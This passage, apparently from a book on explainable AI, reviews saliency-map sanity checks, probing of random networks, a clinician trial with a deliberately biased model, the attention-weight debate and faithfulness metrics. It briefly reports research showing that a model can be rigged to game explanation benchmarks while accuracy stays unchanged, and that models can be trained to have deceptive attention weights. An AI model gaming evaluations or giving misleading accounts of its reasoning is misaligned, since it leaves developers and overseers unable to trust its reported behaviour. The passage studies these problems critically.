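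Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. In two of the networks discussed in the Grad-CAM paper, the grid was 14 by 14. On a film 35 cm wide, each cell would be 2.5 cm wide, enough to include a cloudy patch, a piece of rib and part of the heart's border. Guided Grad-CAM, introduced in the same paper, multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map to give finer detail.

### A map in the right place

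A heat map marks a place in an image but doesn't show which property of that place raised the model's score, as with the labelled apple that CLIP took for a phone. A radiologist who has noticed a cloudy patch in the lower right lung, and then sees a heat map covering the same patch, will naturally conclude that the model found what she found, but it may have responded to a different property of that patch.

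The original evidence for Grad-CAM included the same kind of agreement. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest bright region of each map and compared it with the box that people had drawn around the object. For the network's top guess, the error rate was 56.5%, against 61.1% for a method based on plain gradients. But a map scores well on this test by highlighting the object, so if a network recognised boats by the water around them, a faithful map would score badly. Selvaraju and colleagues also report that Grad-CAM's maps closely resemble those from a slower method, which covers one patch of the image at a time and measures how far the score falls. This is better evidence of faithfulness because the slower method intervenes on the image.

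Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that a map's appearance proves little. They compared maps from several methods with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output, although an edge detector uses no model or training data. They warn that people who read the highlighted edges as an explanation risk confirmation bias. On a chest X-ray, the ribs, heart and diaphragm all have strong edges, so a map that only traced edges would still look anatomically sensible.

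### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests that don't depend on anyone's opinion of where the map should be.

The weights test compared heat maps of the same image before and after the trained network's parameters were replaced with random numbers. One version randomised the layers in stages, starting from the output layer and working down. This took 17 stages in Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into object categories. Another version randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. If a map depends on what the network learned, it should change a great deal.

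The labels test compared heat maps from a network trained on the true labels with those from a network trained on shuffled labels. The second network was trained until it fitted more than 95% of the shuffled labels on its training images. Such a network can only memorise, so it does no better than guessing on new images. The test used small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

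Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as they should in both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when the weights became random. With shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly, but they still gave positive relevance to most of the digit.

Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. After several stages of randomisation, the bird in the photograph was still visible in the maps, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled. The correlation between the old and new rankings fell to zero almost at once when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, but stayed high when they ignored them. An analyst judging the maps by eye could easily accept one from a network that had learned nothing useful.

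"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses simple arithmetic to explain why a heat map from a random network can still resemble the image. Some methods multiply each pixel's value by its gradient. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the background stays blank and the digit shows up, however meaningless the gradients are. To explain the edge-like maps, the paper analyses a network with a single filter. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the units around it are active. In a uniform area the same units are active everywhere, and the pattern changes only at an edge, so a map can pick out edges even if the filter is random.

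The weights test works because everything a network learns in training is in its parameters. Randomising them removes all of it and leaves the image and the network's layout. If the map stays the same, the image and the layout were enough to produce it. If a method draws the same map over the lungs for a network that detects pneumonia well and for an untrained one, a radiologist cannot tell from the map which network she is using, so the map does not show what the trained network learned about pneumonia. Adebayo and colleagues use CT scans to make the same point about labels. If an explanation stays the same after the diagnoses are randomised, it does not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

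They acknowledge that such a map may still carry information about the network's architecture, which can matter because even untrained networks turn images into useful representations.

### What passing the test proves

The test has no agreed pass mark. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two methods as having fully passed and notes that, for some of the others, the similarity scores and the look of the maps suggested different results. Even Grad-CAM's pass depends on the measure. By one index of structural similarity, its maps for the randomised Inception network stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Researchers still use the test and have to choose a measure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier and reports that one kind of correlation fell faster than another on the same maps when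 the final layer was randomised.

The test's result also depends on the images. A white digit on a black background leaves little else for a map to highlight, so two maps can look alike even when the method depends on the model. A large, detailed X-ray with a small abnormality would be a more demanding test than most of those Adebayo and colleagues ran.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the test as a necessary condition that any explanation method should satisfy. It remarks that SmoothGrad passes even though its map for a random network turns into a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise. Failing the test can rule a method out, but passing does not show that the method works. For example, a useless method that scrambled the network's weights into a pattern of coloured squares and laid it over the X-ray would pass, because the pattern would change completely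 with the weights. Plain gradients also pass, yet they were among the methods that did little better than guessing on images in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments. Adebayo and colleagues offered their work as a step towards better evaluation, not as a verdict on existing methods.

### Dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the concern to most of the field. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. The paper uses "dead salmon" for cases in interpretability where someone runs a full analysis on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism and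 still gets an explanation.

Its survey covers four families of methods. For feature attribution, it cites the sanity checks. In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier to predict a property from a network's activations, and the survey cites studies that accurately recovered information from random representations. Sparse autoencoders are second networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few concepts from a long list. Using them, Heap and colleagues found apparently interpretable concepts in language models with random weights. Causal methods intervene on the network and should be less prone to this problem, but Méloux and colleagues, and Sutter and colleagues, still obtained explanations of random networks with them.

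The paper's own experiments are on probing. One trained probes on BERT, an older language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer clearly beat guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of 100 copies of BERT with random weights, though the trained model showed a growing advantage in the later layers. When probes identified parts of speech, only the trained model's middle layers beat the random copies.

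BERT may still represent sentiment or grammar. The words "terrible" and "wonderful" enter the network as different numbers, and some of that difference survives random layers, so a probe can detect it without the model having computed anything. The important measure is therefore how much the trained model adds. In a test on place names with Pythia-160m, a small language model, a probe on the model's input representations already explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. When the layers above were random, the figure dropped to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model did slightly better than its input, and by its final layers it did much better than the random versions. This result supports a weaker form of the original claim that language models encode geography.

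*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They would first state which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. For a heat map on an X-ray, the questions could be how far the pneumonia score would fall if someone covered each patch, the explanation would be a grid of numbers, and the error would be the gap between the predicted and actual falls. The best explanation e is the one with the smallest average error,

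L(e) = E[ D(true answer, answer from e) ]

where D measures the gap and the average runs over the chosen questions. Researchers would report that error and how uncertain it is, and would compare the result with explicit alternatives, such as networks with random weights. If B random networks go through the same analysis, then

p = (1 + number of random networks that fit at least as well) / (B + 1)

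If the trained pneumonia network's heat maps predict the effects of covering patches better than the maps of all 20 random networks, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If the maps of three random networks predict them at least as well, p is 4/21, or 0.19, and the fit is no evidence that the trained network's maps reflect anything it learned.

The paper calls this comparison a low bar. The deeper problem, it argues, is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well. Dombrowski and colleagues built images for which a network's output stays the same while the heat map changes arbitrarily. A larger sample would not settle which map is right, so the paper recommends asking questions that better distinguish between the explanations, or reporting all the explanations that fit. Researchers who study circuits have the same difficulty. The paper's framework also lets researchers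 choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, as long as they state the choice. It excludes studies of what people understand, so it can't show whether heat maps help a hospital's doctors.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested that directly in a randomised experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

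Each clinician began with two cases without AI, followed by six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions without them. BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial registration, describes some of the biases. One model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and another always gave a high likelihood of heart failure to patients with a body mass index of at least 30. Both models gave the standard predictions for the other two conditions, so they would not have looked broken overall.

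Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no heat map | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

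The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss caused by the biased model, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave clinicians doing worse than with no AI.

The maps did expose the problem. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the University of Michigan's account of the study, that the maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had meant the errors to be obvious and had expected participants to notice them. The loss was mainly in specificity, the share of absent conditions that clinicians correctly ruled out, as one would expect if they accepted diagnoses that the biased model made too often.

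A bright patch over a bone helps a clinician only if they realise that bone density reflects age, infer that the model is using age as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia, and then discount the prediction. An engineer comparing hundreds of maps might spot the pattern, but a clinician with one patient sees only one odd map. The setting may also have affected the results, since the participants, whose median age was 34, were answering a web survey and had no real patient to examine.

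*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Because the order was fixed, some of the gain might have come from seeing the scans again. In another of the eight, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM highly for understandability and trust, but the survey could not show whether the maps improved anyone's decisions. Together with Jabbour and colleagues' results, this suggests that clinicians like heat maps even though the maps help them little.

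### Faithful to the model and wrong about the patient

Whether an explanation matches the model and whether the model is right about the patient need separate evidence. If the maps over the bones were faithful, they correctly described the biased model, even though its diagnoses were wrong. A model can also make the right diagnosis while its heat map merely traces the edges of the lungs.

A model can be accurate, and its explanation faithful, even when it relies on features that don't cause the outcome. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model by Deasy and colleagues that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records, and one of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest. An explanation that ranked the visit highly would be faithful, and the predictions would stay accurate as long as the hospital's habits didn't change. Any doctor would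 see that the visit doesn't cause the death, but this kind of mistake is harder to notice with X-rays. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* cites a study of pneumonia detection by Zech and colleagues, using 158,323 X-rays from three institutions, in which the model's good results came from spurious correlations.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that the problem would remain even if the model were perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful. Reliability tests compare predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model. Neither test examines the mechanism of the disease, so neither can show that the model's computation matches that mechanism.

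Oh and Jin accept that, for prediction, a doctor who wants a diagnosis needs an accurate model, not the mechanism. By their argument, a hospital choosing an X-ray model should ask how it performed on patients like its own, and a heat map can't replace that record. They object when researchers use an explanation to make claims about the disease. If heat maps for a reliable heart failure model kept highlighting a part of the lung that textbooks don't mention, the pattern would suggest a hypothesis worth investigating, but supporting it would take existing medical knowledge or new experiments on patients.

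## Attention weights and the measurement of faithfulness

Researchers produce feature attributions and heat maps by applying separate methods to a finished model. Many networks that process text, however, already compute a number for each word, called an attention weight, while producing an answer. Attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so they look like a feature attribution that requires no separate method. In 2019 two papers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, partly because researchers had no agreed way to measure faithfulness. They still don't, and common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

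### A weight for every word

Consider a network that decides whether a film review is positive. In the design that Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied, it takes five steps:

1. Turn each word into a list of numbers.
2. Pass the lists through an encoder, which produces a new list hₜ, called a hidden state, for each position t in the text. The encoder here was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text both forwards and backwards, so hₜ depends on the surrounding words as well as the word at t.
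3. Give each hidden state a relevance score uₜ, using a small function whose parameters the network learns in training.
4. Convert the scores into attention weights, αₜ = exp(uₜ) / Σ exp(uⱼ).
5. Average the hidden states using these weights, h = Σ αₜhₜ, and compute the prediction from h.

If three words have relevance scores of 2, 1 and 0, their attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A hidden state with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to the average, so the heavily weighted words seem responsible for the prediction. LIME needs many altered copies of an input and SHAP needs a baseline, but attention weights need neither, and many papers printed them as heat maps over the text. Jain and Wallace quote Li and colleagues, who in 2016 called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models", and admit that one of them had made similar claims. Some researchers considered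 attention inherently interpretable.

The second step is the weak point. The weight at "waste" applies to a hidden state that may also contain information from the rest of the review, and information about "waste" may have spread to other words' hidden states.

### Jain and Wallace's two tests

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights are faithful explanations, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both expectations on film reviews, news, tweets and hospital discharge summaries, and on some question-answering and inference tasks.

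"Attention is not Explanation" compares attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a word is deleted. The comparison uses Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. On full-length film reviews, attention and gradients had an average τ of 0.37, meaning they put roughly 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On messages about hockey and baseball, τ was about 0.1. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention.

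They then replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, and τ rose to about 0.65 on both the film reviews and the sports messages. This fits their suspicion that the BiLSTM was mixing information from different words before the network assigned attention weights.

Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as ground truth, and they conceded that it is unclear how high their correlation with attention should be. A long review contains many unimportant words, and their roughly random order lowers the rank correlation τ. Jain and Wallace doubted that this explained attention's low correlation with the other measures, since the same words should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores. But they acknowledged that attention might still agree well with the other measures on the few most important words.

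The other test changed only the weights and kept everything else fixed. Jain and Wallace first shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. Then they searched for "adversarial" weights, as different as possible from the originals, that changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01.

Jain and Wallace examined a network's score for a review that called a film a waste of time. The score was 0.01, which is strongly negative, and the network's attention weights highlighted "waste". Shuffling the weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace also found weights that highlighted "was" instead and still produced a score of 0.01. They argued that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the score, so a heat map that highlighted either one would be misleading.

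For most of the datasets, it was easy to find different attention weights that left the prediction about the same. The main exception was discharge summaries of patients whom the network identified as diabetic. A few words are strong evidence of diabetes, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

The averaging in the last step helps explain why the search so often succeeded. If the encoder has spread the evidence so widely that each hidden state would lead to a negative prediction by itself, almost any average of them will too.

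### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the agreement test convincing but criticized the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had overwritten a trained network's attention weights separately for each text. The network would not have produced those weights itself, because it learned its attention function and its other parameters together. The search also had a lot of freedom. An average film review in the data has 179 words, so there are 179 weights to adjust and only one output to hold steady. Jain and Wallace had already acknowledged part of this criticism, noting that the adversarial weights might be unlikely under the network's own attention function.

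Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own, all on BiLSTM classifiers. In the simplest, they gave every word the same attention weight and retrained the network. F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the sports messages. They dropped both datasets because attention cannot explain much about a network that performs nearly as well without learned attention weights. On the diabetes task, F1 fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

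Next they trained the same network eight times from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary from this alone. The weights varied surprisingly little for short film-review sentences but a lot for records of patients without diabetes, so it is less remarkable that Jain and Wallace could find very different weights for those patients.

For a third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole network to be the adversary. It learned to copy the original network's predictions while moving its attention away from the original's, by minimising

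L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ∥ α_b)

The first term is the difference between the two networks' predictions, the second is the divergence between their attention weights, and λ sets how much the divergence counts. Unlike the overwritten weights, the weights trained this way come from one working model that handles every text. On full film reviews, one adversary was as accurate as the original, and its predictions differed by only 0.022 on average. Its attention weights diverged from the original's by 0.615, out of a maximum of about 0.69. Jain and Wallace were right that a network can reach the same predictions with very different attention, though Wiegreffe and Pinter thought the earlier method had considerably exaggerated how easy this was. In a review that praised "brilliant and moving performances", the overwriting method had put all the weight on one word, while a trained adversary kept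 several words above 0.1.

In their last test, they checked whether the weights are useful outside the network that produced them. They gave fixed weights to a simple classifier that processes each word without its context, trained it, and measured its F1 score.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
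| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original network's weights worked better than those the simple classifier learned on its own, and the adversary's weights were much worse on every task except anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about which words matter.

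That conclusion seems right for the task, but it does not show that the original network relied on those words. The adversary classified film reviews as well as the original did, even though its weights were a poor guide to the important words, so its hidden states must have carried the information about those words instead. An ordinary network could do the same to some extent, and a reader could not tell from the heat map.

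### Whether an explanation must be the only one

The two sides also disagreed about whether an explanation has to be unique. Jain and Wallace argued that if other attention weights give the same prediction, that is evidence against the original weights as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention offers one possible explanation, and that finding another does not make it false.

If a review contains both "dreadful" and "waste", and either would be enough for a negative verdict, a heat map that highlights only "waste" is incomplete, but the word did support the verdict. Jain and Wallace anticipated this case and thought a model should then highlight every plausible explanation, though they accepted that others might be satisfied with one that is merely sufficient. The example of "was" is harder to defend, because nobody thinks that "was" makes a review negative. Its hidden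 state had probably absorbed information from the rest of the review. In that case, the weights accurately describe positions in the network but don't reliably show which words mattered, and this applies to the weight on "waste" as well.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the importance of alternative attention weights depends on what the reader wants from an explanation. Someone who wants only a plausible explanation needn't worry about the alternatives and should ask people to judge it. They agreed that the alternatives are a reason for caution if the reader wants the one faithful account of how inputs lead to outputs, so the two papers are closer on this point than their titles suggest.

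Jacovi and Goldberg, writing the following year, traced disputes of this kind to three assumptions that researchers make, often without stating them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

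In their reading, Jain and Wallace relied on the second assumption, while Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial experiment depended more on the first. If models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way, as the first assumption holds, then attention weights are not faithful explanations, because the adversary made nearly the same predictions with different weights. But the assumption is doubtful. Two clerks can reach the same total by adding a column from the top or from the bottom, and accurate accounts of their work would differ. Rudin made a similar point about models fitted to the COMPAS scores.

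Jacovi and Goldberg, who did not necessarily endorse these assumptions, objected that researchers kept using them to produce counterexamples instead of judging faithfulness by degree. The attention experiments already allow this kind of judgement. Attention and gradients had a τ of 0.81 with a simple encoder on the anaemia task, but close to zero with the BiLSTM on sports messages. An engineer would find figures like these for her own model and task more useful than a yes-or-no verdict on attention in general.

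There is some experimental support for keeping human approval out of tests of faithfulness. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) tested whether models relied on the passages that people had marked as evidence for an answer. The passages did not necessarily score well, and the results varied between kinds of model, from logistic regression to neural networks. Benchmarks that treat human markings as the correct explanation can therefore penalise a faithful explanation.

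### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

If people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, they can instead delete the words that an explanation picks out and see how the model responds. DeYoung, Jain, Wallace and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into two standard measures in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the supporting evidence in each text. ERASER scores an explanation's agreement with those markings separately from its faithfulness.

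The explanation here is a rationale R, a set of words taken from the text x. It can come from any attribution method by keeping the words with the highest scores. Let s be the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Then

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

The sufficiency score measures how much the model's confidence drops when it sees only the rationale, so, confusingly, a low score means the rationale is sufficient. The comprehensiveness score measures how much confidence drops when the rationale is removed, so a high score is good.

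Suppose a text has three words, A, B and C, and the model gives these scores:

| Words the model sees | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.9 |
| A | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 |
| B and C | 0.8 |
| A and C | 0.5 |

Suppose a model gives its prediction a probability of 0.9, and two explanations pick out different parts of the input, A and B. The sufficiency gap is the drop in that probability when the model sees only the selected part, so a smaller gap indicates a more faithful explanation. The gap is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 for A and 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 for B, so A is more faithful by this measure. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the selected part is removed, so a larger drop indicates a more faithful explanation. It is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 for A and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for B, so B is more faithful by this measure.

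Both calculations are correct. Removing A changes the output little, because B and C together still produce 0.8. Removing B changes it much more, but B has little effect without the others. Highlighting a word on a screen could mean that the word by itself goes furthest towards the verdict, in which case highlighting A is right, or that the verdict depends most on that word, in which case highlighting A is wrong.

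### Infidelity

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to a set of words and ignore how much weight an explanation gives each one. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure for the numbers themselves. Given attributions φ and a change I to the input,

infidelity = E[ (Σ φᵢIᵢ − (s(x) − s(x − I)))² ]

The sum Σ φᵢIᵢ is the fall in score that the attributions predict, and s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared gap between them over a chosen range of changes, so lower is better. When the change deletes words, Iᵢ is 1 for each deleted word and 0 for the rest.

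Infidelity depends heavily on the choice of changes. With the three-word text, a researcher might delete one word, either A or B. Or she might delete two words, leaving only A or only B. The table gives the infidelity of two sets of attributions under each choice, with both deletions equally likely.

| Attributions for A, B, C | Deleting A or B | Leaving only A or only B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 |
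| 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.04 | 0 |

The first set correctly predicts that deleting A alone lowers the model's output by 0.1 and that deleting B alone lowers it by 0.4. But for the text reduced to A, it predicts a fall of 0.8, when the real fall is 0.6. The second set is accurate for reduced texts but not for single deletions, and it ranks A above B, while the first ranks B above A. So even with a single measure, which set scores better can depend on what the researcher deletes.

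Yeh and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the changes are tiny adjustments to one feature at a time, the attributions with the lowest infidelity are gradients. If the changes set one feature at a time to zero, the best attributions come from occlusion, which measures the effect of covering each feature. If they remove random groups of features with a particular weighting, the best attributions are Shapley values. Yeh and colleagues present this dependence on the choice of changes as a strength, since it unifies many methods and lets researchers design new ones. It also means a bank could make SHAP charts look like the most faithful option by choosing the changes for which Shapley values are optimal.

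Yeh and colleagues also studied sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly. Low sensitivity is good because applicants with nearly identical files and scores should not receive very different reasons. But sensitivity would also be zero if a bank sent every applicant the same explanation. They therefore recommend reducing sensitivity only moderately, which in most of their experiments also reduced infidelity.

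### Inputs the model never saw

All of these measures run the model on damaged inputs, except when the changes are very small. If a model was trained on whole film reviews, its training data contained no review reduced to the word "waste" or with its adjectives removed. When the model's score falls on such an input, the missing words may have mattered, or the fall may only reflect how unlike the training data the input is. In the worked example, the scores of 0.3 and 0.2 for a single word might reflect little more than how the model treats very short texts. This objection applies especially to sufficiency when the rationale is short, because nearly all of the text is removed.

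The problem resembles SHAP's difficulty with missing values, and the remedies also involve compromises. Yeh and colleagues point out that removing scattered pixels from a photograph loses little information because neighbouring pixels are similar, so they remove square patches instead. The ROAR procedure of Hooker and colleagues retrains the model on inputs with features removed. The new model learns to handle the gaps, but it is no longer the model being explained.

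Damaged inputs also make cheating possible. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) raised the ERASER scores of existing models by adding a procedure that relies on a detector to tell the test's different kinds of input apart. On a set of articles about clinical trials, comprehensiveness rose from 0.13 to 0.61 for attention and from 0.05 to 0.65 for randomly chosen words, while the model's accuracy stayed the same. Because a developer could get a good score without any real explanation, the scores are of little use as evidence when they come from someone with an interest in the result.

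### Choosing among measures that disagree

Reversals like the one between A and B also occur beyond three-word texts. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can each contradict the other two. The proof uses one model, three explanations, and one input with four features and a score of 20. The rationale is the two features with the highest attributions, and infidelity is measured by removing one feature at a time.

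| Attributions | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | Features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one measure. Removing feature 1 lowers the model's score by 12 points, and removing any other single feature lowers it by at most 3, so the first explanation seems right when features are removed one at a time. But removing features 3 and 4 together lowers the score by 19 points, more than removing 1 and 2 together. The model is not especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

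Shanklin and colleagues argue that such measures assess different things, rather than the same quantity with different accuracy. Each measure settles three questions that the word "faithfulness" leaves open: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model would support the explanation, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight published measures in these terms. Some test whether the attributions predict changes in the score, some whether the score depends on the chosen features, and others whether those features are enough to support it. A list of highlighted words doesn't specify what it claims, and no measure is neutral between the possible claims, so someone has to specify the claim before measuring whether it is true.

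Shanklin and colleagues' framework covers only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. It excludes tests that change the model, such as the weight randomisation test used on heat maps. This makes the underlying agreement among the eight measures look greater than it might be across the whole field. A researcher who thinks an explanation must describe the internal computation would not accept any of the eight as a full test, and Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that this would be a different conception of faithfulness. Their argument is still persuasive within its scope, and it applies directly to the worked example.

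They recommend choosing a measure by considering what the explanation is about, what rules govern it and what purpose it serves. They apply this advice to a procedure by Nair and colleagues at the American bank Wells Fargo for selecting the reasons given for a credit refusal. The procedure uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and an approved reference applicant's score among the factors, then reports those with the largest shares.

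The advice fairly clearly supports using a reference close to the borderline. The notice has to explain why the bank refused the application instead of approving it, and it should show the applicant where she fell short. Official guidance on Regulation B also gives, as one acceptable method, a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows a borderline reference, but their illustration used a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every item.

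The Shapley formula is less decisive when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The formula splits the 4 equally between the two interacting factors, giving each 2, so a notice that lists the top two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If that figure were a clerical error, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

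Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If the bank applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, changing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of the penalty to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues do not prescribe a measure, but ask whoever uses one to report it and explain why they chose it. A bank that followed this advice would at least have to say whether its notice lists the largest shares of the score or the most useful corrections, which a claim of "faithful explanations" alone would leave unclear.

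### Attention in current work

Attention weights no longer have special status as explanations. As early as 2019, DeYoung and colleagues wrote that the weights do not in general explain predictions faithfully, and they cited work by Pruthi and colleagues showing that a developer can easily train a model to have deceptive weights. DeYoung and colleagues preferred "hard" attention, in which one component selects a snippet and a second receives only that snippet. The snippet contains everything the second component used, but it doesn't explain why the first component selected it.

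By 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* listed attention as one of several ways to score the words in a text, alongside gradients, LIME and Shapley values. Researchers have been adapting these methods to the language models behind current chatbots. Those models are transformers, which apply attention in many successive layers. Each layer mixes information between positions, so a weight in a late layer is even harder to assign to a particular word than in the networks of 2019. Studies of circuits instead treat attention as part of a proposed mechanism, such as the induction head, and researchers can intervene on it to see whether the prediction changes.

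The theoretical question is still open. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides of the 2019 dispute relied mainly on experiments and that neither has definitive theoretical support. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, have since argued that the formal case against attention is mistaken. They extract the part of the weights that affects the output, which they call efficient attention, and report that on four datasets it provides minimal necessary and sufficient conditions for the prediction. Their claim covers tasks that require context and models in which attention already plays an explanatory role, so an engineer would still have to find out whether her model is one of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal weights is a simple way to start.

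## The DARPA programme and the questions users ask

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran an explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021 that started with the person who would receive the explanation. By contrast, an engineer can compute sufficiency, comprehensiveness or infidelity without showing the explanation to anyone. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha define explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. By this definition, a perfectly faithful explanation that no user can follow does not make a system explainable. DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" partly because the programme's team was interested in the psychology of explanation.

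### Aims and teams

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) presented the programme's plan to prospective researchers. The plan had one technical area for building explainable systems and another for a psychological model of explanation. Its stated goal was to let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. An end user might be an intelligence analyst deciding which of a system's recommendations to pursue, or an operator sending an autonomous vehicle along a route.

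Gunning and Aha list six questions that such a user should be able to answer: why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. A SHAP chart or a heat map is mainly meant to answer the first question. To learn when a system fails, the analyst needs evidence from many cases.

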